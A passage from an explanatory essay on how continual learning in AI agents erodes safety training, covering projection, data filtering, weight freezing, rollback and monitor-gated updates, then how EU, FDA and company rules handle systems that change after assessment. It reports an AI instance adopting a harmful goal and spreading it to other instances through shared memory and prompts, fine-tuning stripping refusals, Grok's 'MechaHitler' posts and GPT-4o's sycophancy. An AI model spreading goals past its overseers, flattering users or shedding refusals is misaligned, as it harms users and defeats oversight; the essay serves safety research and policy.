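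This result doesn't directly contradict Guo and colleagues'. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter harm out of partly harmful training, while SafeAnchor protects existing refusals during harmless training. SafeAnchor also finds its directions by measuring sensitivity on safety examples, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used past weight changes. But if the same directions serve both safety and learning, an agent that keeps learning will eventually need the ones that projection blocks.

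### Why a small distance in weights is not enough

A limit on the distance between the current and released weights treats all directions alike, but behaviour does not depend equally on all of them. For a small change Δθ, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the loss of an aligned behaviour as

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The matrix F measures how sensitive the behaviour is to moving the weights in each direction. If the sensitivity is 10,000 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving the weights by 0.01 changes the behaviour by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.0000005 in the second. In a model with billions of weights, a random change barely moves the weights along a few sensitive directions, so tests with random changes make the model look robust. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 3% of the weights, chosen for their role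 in safety, made safety collapse.

They also show how training can reach a sensitive direction that it initially avoids. Suppose a new task mainly needs the weight a, refusals depend on the weight s, both start at 0, and the loss is

½(a − 1)² − c a s

At the start, the slope along s is zero, so checking the first gradient doesn't reveal any threat to refusals. Early in training, a grows at a rate of about 1, so a ≈ t. The force on s is ca, or about ct, so s grows to about ct²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to s², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

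Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this law. It holds early in training if safety depends strongly on a few directions, the first gradients don't point along them, and the curvature of the loss bends the training path towards them. Their basic version also assumes that the released model is already perfectly aligned. The experiments don't show the same acceleration. With ordinary fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues found that the safety score fell by 13, 17, 18, 11 and 8 points over the five subjects, although this score measures something different from the loss in the theorem.

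In the example, a rule that removed the s component from every update would keep s at 0. But in a large network, the sensitive directions change as the weights move. When Guo and colleagues stopped recomputing these directions, SafeAnchor's score after three subjects fell from 85.2 to 80.1.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, where they used projection for the opposite purpose, to protect general abilities during safety training. Safety training alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of factual questions from 3.33% to 1.57%. With projection, the score was 3.35% when they recomputed the directions every five steps and 1.50% when they never recomputed them. They present their method as a local approximation with no global guarantee.

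### Choosing what the agent learns from

Bach and colleagues filter the training examples and leave the update rule unchanged. In each batch, they first discard examples with unusually high or low loss. From the rest, they keep a fifth of the original batch size, choosing the examples whose gradients are closest to the median in size. They compare this with several methods, including O-LoRA, which trains each new task in directions at right angles to those of earlier tasks. Each table cell gives the AdvBench attack success rate followed by the task score, both averaged over the stages of training.

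| Model | Ordinary training | Random selection | O-LoRA | Median gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7%, 59.1 | 31.1%, 58.9 | 16.5%, 55.7 | 10.2%, 60.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2%, 46.5 | 31.9%, 46.8 | 23.3%, 47.9 | 18.3%, 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6%, 54.2 | 11.8%, 55.0 | 6.8%, 58.8 | 6.0%, 58.1 |

The selection improved safety without clearly lowering task scores. Random selection also helped, so part of the benefit may come from training on fewer examples. Limiting the size of gradients instead of discarding examples barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, which still had an attack success rate of 31.2%. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made all three models even safer, but lowered their task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

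It is unclear whether these gains would last over a longer sequence of tasks. The experiment had only four, and even with selection, the LLaMA model's attack success rate had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, mostly because it varied between stages. The method also requires 51% more computation.

Examples with large gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median. A programmer's corrections are often short too, so the filter might discard corrections that the agent should learn from.

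Filtering can't guarantee safety either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that outlier examples that conflict with safety are enough to damage it, but that training without them can do similar damage by changing how late layers turn the model's recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

Some protective methods can make a model less safe. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports a 99% attack success rate in a medical setting for Vaccine, a method that alters a model's internal representations during training to make it more robust. According to the paper, these alterations push the model towards harmful behaviour when it has no harmful examples to learn from. Vaccine had improved safety in Guo and colleagues' comparison, so a developer can't assume that a method that helps with one kind of work will help with another.

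### Fixed and changeable parts

A developer could freeze the weights that matter most for safety and train the others. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B with four kinds of attack. The average attack score, where lower is safer, was 53.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen, and 18.4 with half frozen.

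Freezing single weights is inefficient because safety depends on combinations of them. Suppose refusals depend on w₁ + w₂. If the developer freezes w₁, training can still change the sum through w₂. If the developer instead represents the two weights by their sum and difference, freezing the sum protects refusals completely, and training can still change the difference.

Kim and colleagues use the model's activations on harmful requests and refusals to find suitable combinations. They rewrite each weight matrix in terms of these combinations, freeze the 10% of the new coordinates that most affect refusals, and train the rest. The attack score fell to 14.7, lower than after freezing half of the original weights. However, they choose the coordinates only once, before fine-tuning. If an agent learned for months, the coordinates might need to be chosen again, as with the directions for projection.

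Adapters, as in Macaron V1, are a simpler and easily reversible way to separate the parts. But they don't keep behaviour fixed, because the output depends on both the frozen base and the adapter. An adapter can remove refusals, for example.

### Repeating, gating and rolling back

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a company could give an agent a little character training every day before redeploying it. Guo and colleagues' corrective safety training suggests how much such a session might achieve. A hundred steps recovered 1.9 points of the safety score and 200 recovered 2.7, but 400 recovered only 2.9 and lowered the task score by 0.4. Mixing 10% safety examples into all the training also left a large and growing loss. Repeated safety training therefore seems to work better when combined with another limit.

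Safety training can also erase what the agent has learned at work. The projection that Sun and colleagues used to protect factual knowledge might prevent this, but only for abilities represented in its reference examples. When they protected only helpfulness, the score on factual questions recovered to just 1.94%. A developer would therefore also need reference examples of the team's habits.

A gated update takes effect only after a check. The check can apply to a whole new version, as with Composer, or to a single experience, in which case the agent doesn't learn from any output that a monitor rejects. According to the post, this rule would probably reduce the agent's ability only slightly. However, the agent must not learn from the monitor's scores, just as it must not learn from its tests. Even if the scores stay hidden, checking one experience at a time can miss drift that builds up over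 many individually acceptable experiences.

Rollback requires saving the whole joint state, including the notes and the optimizer's memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and Adam's two running averages add 56 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Saving the state after each of 146 updates in a month would take about 10 terabytes. If learning changed only an adapter of 10 million weights, the saves would take about 15 gigabytes, not counting the notes.

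The developer then has to decide how far back to go. If a fault persists once it has appeared, eight tests are enough to find the first faulty version among 146, because each test halves the range. If the change was gradual, the tests can only find where it crossed a threshold, because no single version is the first faulty one. Rollback also leaves the agent's earlier work in place, such as code it wrote and advice that people followed.

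### What a guarantee would require

A Lyapunov function would give the strongest assurance. It assigns each state z a number V(z), and the developer proves that no permitted update can take the agent from below a chosen level c to above it. For the contraction with q = 0.99, V can be the agent's distance x from a copy that follows a safe reference trajectory. If x is at most 1, the next distance is at most 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 = 1, so the agent stays within distance 1 of the copy forever.

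For a language model, a low V would have to imply safe behaviour on every input that matters, and the proof would have to cover every experience that users or attackers could supply. A measured refusal rate can't serve as V because an ordinary training update can lower it. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that two methods from reinforcement learning, shielding (which blocks unsafe actions) and limits on expected cost, rely on formal descriptions that don't transfer cleanly to general-purpose models.

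A weaker, statistical guarantee is that each accepted version is, with high probability, at least as safe as the one before. Errors accumulate over many updates. If a harmful update passes its test 5% of the time, about seven of 146 harmful updates would get through. To keep the chance of even one error in the month below 5%, the developer must limit each test's error rate to 0.034%. If a harmful version fails 5% of tasks that the old one handled safely, this stricter limit raises the number of failure-free trials needed per update from 59 to 156.

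The extra trials are practical to run, but the other requirements are harder to meet. The trials have to resemble the agent's future work, which the agent's own actions may change. Each update also needs new trials, so that the agent can't adapt to them. The guarantee covers only the behaviour the developer chose to measure.

### Readable text instead of weight changes

Many of these difficulties disappear if the agent keeps its lessons as text, which people can read and edit. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of updating a country's head of state, which takes a one-line edit in a file but risks side effects on other abilities when done in the weights. Lessons kept as text can still be unsafe, as Shao and colleagues' experiments showed, but a developer can find and remove the cause of a problem.

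One objection to keeping an agent's lessons as text is that they may not fit in its context window. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent failed 101 tasks on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and generated 2,428 corrective examples from these failures. The lessons came to about 410,000 tokens, more than one and a half times what its context window holds. Including full records of the failures would have filled nearly twelve windows. The researchers therefore trained separate adapters on the lessons and had the agent choose among them for each task. But an agent can search its notes and read only the relevant ones, and in the same experiments a short, relevant text helped.

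A deeper objection is that some skills can't be written down, as in Patel's saxophone example. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, make a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose an agent has to combine any two of k concepts, which gives N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. It answers correctly if its store contains the pair, and otherwise with accuracy of at most A. To reach a target accuracy of B, it needs at least

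N (B − A)/(1 − A)

stored examples. With 100 concepts, A = 50% and B = 90%, this is 3,960 examples, and with 200 concepts it is 15,920. A model that learns the underlying rule in its weights needs a number of examples that depends on how complex the rule is, not directly on the number of pairs. If the rule stays equally simple, doubling the concepts need not require more examples.

The theorem assumes that the frozen model can't work out the rule from the examples it retrieves. If someone can state the rule in a sentence and the model can follow it, A rises to the target and the advantage of weight changes disappears. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and no approach wins in all the experiments they review. Retrieved text works particularly well for facts, but in one direct comparison, an agent that stored its reflections in its weights outperformed one that stored them externally, and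 its lead was larger on unfamiliar types of question. Xu and colleagues recommend text for everyday use and a separate, controlled process for weight changes when a lasting skill justifies the risk.

Researchers still disagree about how much of an agent's work needs that second process. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that interpretable learning could automate most office jobs. It also quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can do open-ended learning, meaning inventing one new field after another without human help. Byrnes argues that if they can, they will have to change their weights, because no context window could make up for centuries of new ideas missing from their training.

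## What laws and company policies assume

No matter where an agent stores what it learns, someone has to decide when it has changed too much for its earlier assessment to apply. A rule for this has to define what counts as the same system, which changes create new duties, and who has to notice those changes.

| Rules | What counts as the same system | What creates new duties | Who has to notice |
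|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | The assessed system, including changes planned in advance | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The provider, or whoever made the change |
| EU, general-purpose models | Every later version from the original developer | Another company's training, above a third of the original compute | The company that did the training |
| US, medical devices | The authorized device, including changes in an approved plan | A significant change outside the plan | The manufacturer |
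| AI companies' own policies | Usually one version of a model | A more capable model, or months of further training | The company |

These laws and policies mostly rely on whoever changes a system to notice the change. That works when people decide to make the change. A learning agent changes without any such decision, so its developer may have to discover the change before the rules can have any effect.

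### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually its developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets requirements such as those for accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

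After a "substantial modification", the EU AI Act treats a system as a new one that needs another assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The paper is from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

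Paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, is slightly stricter because it also requires the first assessment to have covered these changes.

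A provider can't list an agent's future weights, but it could describe the learning rule and set limits on measured behaviour. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might document that the tool retrains weekly on recruiters' decisions, that its accuracy will stay above 85%, and that its selection rates for men and women will differ by no more than five percentage points (these numbers are invented). The tool would need no new assessment while it stayed within those limits. CERRE notes that changes beyond the limits in the risk assessment could create new risks and so fall outside the exception.

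This design is sensible and suits learning agents better than critics of pre-release testing sometimes suggest, but its weakness is that the provider chooses the limits. CERRE points out that providers can decide how broadly to define the first assessment, and under a broad enough plan almost any change would count as foreseen. Article 43 also lets providers carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body, for most of the purposes that the Act lists as high-risk, so the same company can write the plan, approve it and check whether the system has kept to it.

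Even when a change is substantial, the provider may not have to repeat every test. CERRE cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which doesn't require new tests of aspects that the change leaves unaffected. That is reasonable for a machine with separate parts, but in a neural network it is hard to know which aspects are unaffected. For instance, training models on insecure code has changed their answers to questions unrelated to code.

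The Act also addresses feedback loops. Under *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool ranks graduates of one university highly. Recruiters then interview and hire more of them, and those decisions become training data that seem to confirm the ranking. The rule clearly covers this case, but it may not cover a loop like Composer's growing habit of asking questions, because a request for clarification isn't obviously a biased output.

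Article 15 also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life and its instructions for use to state its accuracy. If the system keeps learning, that statement can become wrong whether the system improves or gets worse. More practical advice is starting to appear. For example, the *Robustness guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a section on systems that continue to learn, which includes ways they degrade and plans for dealing with it. According to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing its own guidelines on substantial modification as of June 2026.

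### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. Its explanation of the changes to Article 43 mentions paragraph 3, on regulated products, but not the exception for learning systems in paragraph 4. The larger change is to the Act's timetable.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply |
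| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on plans for monitoring systems after release |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for high-risk purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

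The postponement covers only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 15 is in the second section, so its rule on feedback loops doesn't apply yet. Article 43 is in the fifth, so its exception for learning systems has formally applied since August 2026. But the requirements that an assessment would check don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

Systems already on the market before those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, apart from the 2030 deadline for public authorities. The amendment doesn't mention learning in this context, so it's unclear how this rule applies to, for example, a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and retrains itself every week. One could argue that the learning rule is the design and new weights are only its product, in which case the tool could change indefinitely without ever coming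 under the new requirements. If new weights instead count as a significant design change, the tool would lose its exemption soon after the first updates.

The amendment does mention learning in a list of codes that show which kinds of AI an outside assessment body is competent to examine. One code covers systems that learn from their environment, but it is in a group that excludes generative and general-purpose AI. An agent built on a language model falls under separate codes for generative or agentic AI. A body could therefore hold a code for such an agent without holding the one for learning.

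### Modified general-purpose models

Most coding assistants are not high-risk systems, so these rules would not apply to them. They run on general-purpose models, which the Act covers in a separate chapter. CERRE observes that general-purpose systems usually have no baseline for judging whether a modification is substantial, because no conformity assessment has defined their purpose. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a system becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But if an agent with access to a company's files begins to sort job applicants by itself, nobody has chosen that purpose, and CERRE finds the rule poorly suited to this case.

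The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) distinguish between the original developer and everyone else. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's life and never creates a new model. The law will therefore treat the model as the same one however much it learns, and the developer's duties continue throughout its life.

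A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the European Commission assumes the effect is significant when the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold, as the Commission intended.

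The threshold is very high for a learning agent. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and learning from each additional token takes as much compute as it did in the original training. Another company would then have to train the model on 5 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. A personal copy that learned from 10 million tokens a day would take almost 1,400 years. A shared model that learned from 5 billion tokens every five hours would take about seven months, if regulators add all the updates together. Yet as few as ten examples have been enough to compromise a model's safety training, so compute is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed.

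The EU and California's SB 53 also use compute thresholds to determine which models to regulate. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, points out that the amount of compute a developer used before release becomes less informative if a model can gain abilities from its users.

A report from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, discusses measuring a modified model's change in behaviour more directly, as part of deciding whether it is legally a new model. Regulators could compare the two versions' overall abilities or their individual answers, or use indirect measures based on how the model was modified. Comparing individual answers would require a generous tolerance, because answers differ even between repeated training runs. Overall abilities can stay the same even when a modification removes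 the model's refusals, so comparing them could miss that change.

### Plans approved in advance for medical devices

American medical-device law has dealt with a version of this problem since the end of 2022, when Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This resembles the EU's exception for learning systems, but the FDA always reviews the plan.

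An approved plan can cover a device that learns while doctors use it, or new versions that the manufacturer trains in-house and releases one at a time. We therefore can't infer from the number of approved plans how many devices learn in use.

CERRE's example of a hospital shows what such a plan can miss. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. One patient's estimated risk might fall from 12% to 8% as a result. If the ward system treats anyone below 10% as low-risk, it will now wait for worse readings before calling a nurse, although nobody has changed it or tested it with the new scores. The risk to the patient may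 therefore change without any single system undergoing a substantial modification.

Such plans are hard to apply to general-purpose agents for a more basic reason. A device that estimates surgical risk has one task, and its maker can check each new version against what happened to past patients. A coding assistant does thousands of kinds of work, many of them with no correct answer on record. Its developer could promise that it will get better at the team's programming language, but could hardly list everything else that might change. A plan could still work for narrow promises, such as a minimum refusal rate on a fixed set of requests, with the regulator keeping some of those requests secret from the developer.

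### What prompts companies to test again

Early company policies tied new evaluations to the growth of a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for new tests after a fourfold increase, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Both companies have since revised their policies. The time limits would at least have applied to an agent that keeps learning, but it could go through hundreds of updates in six months.

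Companies also publish reports on the risks of individual models. These reports commonly rely on alignment tests run before a model is deployed, even inside the company. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticizes this reliance, arguing that a model could pass such tests honestly and become dangerous later. One instance, given an unusually ambitious task, might adopt a harmful goal that no test had brought out, then pass it on to other instances through shared code, memory files or altered prompts.

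None of this requires the weights to change, although Redwood mentions weight updates during use as another possible route. Redwood considers this the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future, partly because the model wouldn't have to deceive its testers if there was nothing to find at the time of the test. The closest example so far is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, where it could read its own earlier posts and people's reactions to them. That shows how an odd trait can spread, but it is much weaker evidence that a hidden long-term goal would spread, which Redwood thinks is quite unlikely with current models.

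Redwood compared reports from five companies:

| Document | How it treats misalignment that spreads during deployment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos risk report | Analyses it, but leaves it out of the overall assessment |
| Meta, Muse Spark report | Assesses loss of control overall, without mentioning it |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | Gives relevant evidence, for example on monitoring, without mentioning it |
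| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 system card | No substantive analysis of loss of control |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 model card | No substantive analysis of loss of control |

Anthropic was reassured mainly because Mythos wasn't good enough at making long-term plans and secretly carrying them out. Redwood largely agrees but expects that to change soon. It also rejects the argument that a new model is safe because earlier deployments went well, since the new model is more capable and a model may not try to spread its goals without a good opportunity. Redwood wants Anthropic to treat the spread of misalignment as a separate risk and to assess whether a model's motives will stay stable while people use it. An agent that changes its own weights would need the same assessment even if it never communicated with another instance.

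### Competing proposals

Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that the law could automatically require retesting when an agent moves too far from its evaluated state. The strongest objection is that nobody has a measure of this distance that tracks safety. An agent could stop refusing harmful requests while staying within the limit, or exceed the limit harmlessly by learning a new programming language.

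Barez also proposes detailed logs of what an agent has learned from its users. If the agent causes harm, investigators could use the logs to work out whether the original training, later learning or both were responsible. But a log records the data the agent learned from, which doesn't directly show what it learned. OpenAI had complete training records and still needed months to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. Logs of an assistant's work would also contain its customers' code and conversations. The EU's AI Office can already order companies to keep data about some of the systems it supervises, but an order issued after an incident can't recover weights that the developer has already overwritten.

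Barez would also have test reports state how long their results remain valid. This would improve on a certificate with no expiry date, but setting the date depends on a limit to how much effect a single update can have, and no one can yet establish that limit. Barez describes none of these proposals as fully developed.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel proposes inspecting AI companies every month or quarter instead of checking each model before release. These inspections would also cover models that only a company's own staff can use. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos internally from February and released it in June, so a check just before release would have come after four months of use.

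The strongest objection to replacing the check before release with periodic inspections is that an inspection can come too late. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was in use for about five days. A one-day inspection at a random time each month would have had about a one in six chance of happening during those days, and a quarterly one about one in 18. Inspectors could look back at earlier versions if the developer had saved them, but by then users would already have had access to a dangerous model. A government could require both a check before release and inspections afterward.

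Patel also argues that governments shouldn't fix safety rules now, because doing so would entrench an approach designed for a technology that may soon look quite different. The EU's experience partly supports this, since general-purpose models became important enough to need their own chapter only after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. But it also shows how long legislation can take. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. If legislators start only when learning agents are in wide use, the rules could arrive years later.

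Wilf-Townsend also considers having regulators monitor models continuously or examine individual copies, which would catch changes that a test of the released model can't reveal. But continuously monitoring personal copies would amount to watching what people do with them, and examining every copy would be impractical.

The law could also place more responsibility on users and on companies that adapt models. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company retrains the model for insurance work, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to detect or prevent it. Making the developer liable instead would put the burden on the party with the most expertise, but the developer may have had little control over what the model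 learned.

Wilf-Townsend's remaining option is to regulate how developers allow their models to change. The law would then apply to the learning rule, which a developer writes once, even if it produces a hundred thousand different copies of the model. Developers, who understand the system best, would also remain responsible for it. But it would be hard to decide what to permit. If useful and harmful learning use the same directions in the weights, as Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments suggest, a rule strict enough to prevent harmful learning would also prevent much of the useful learning that customers pay for.
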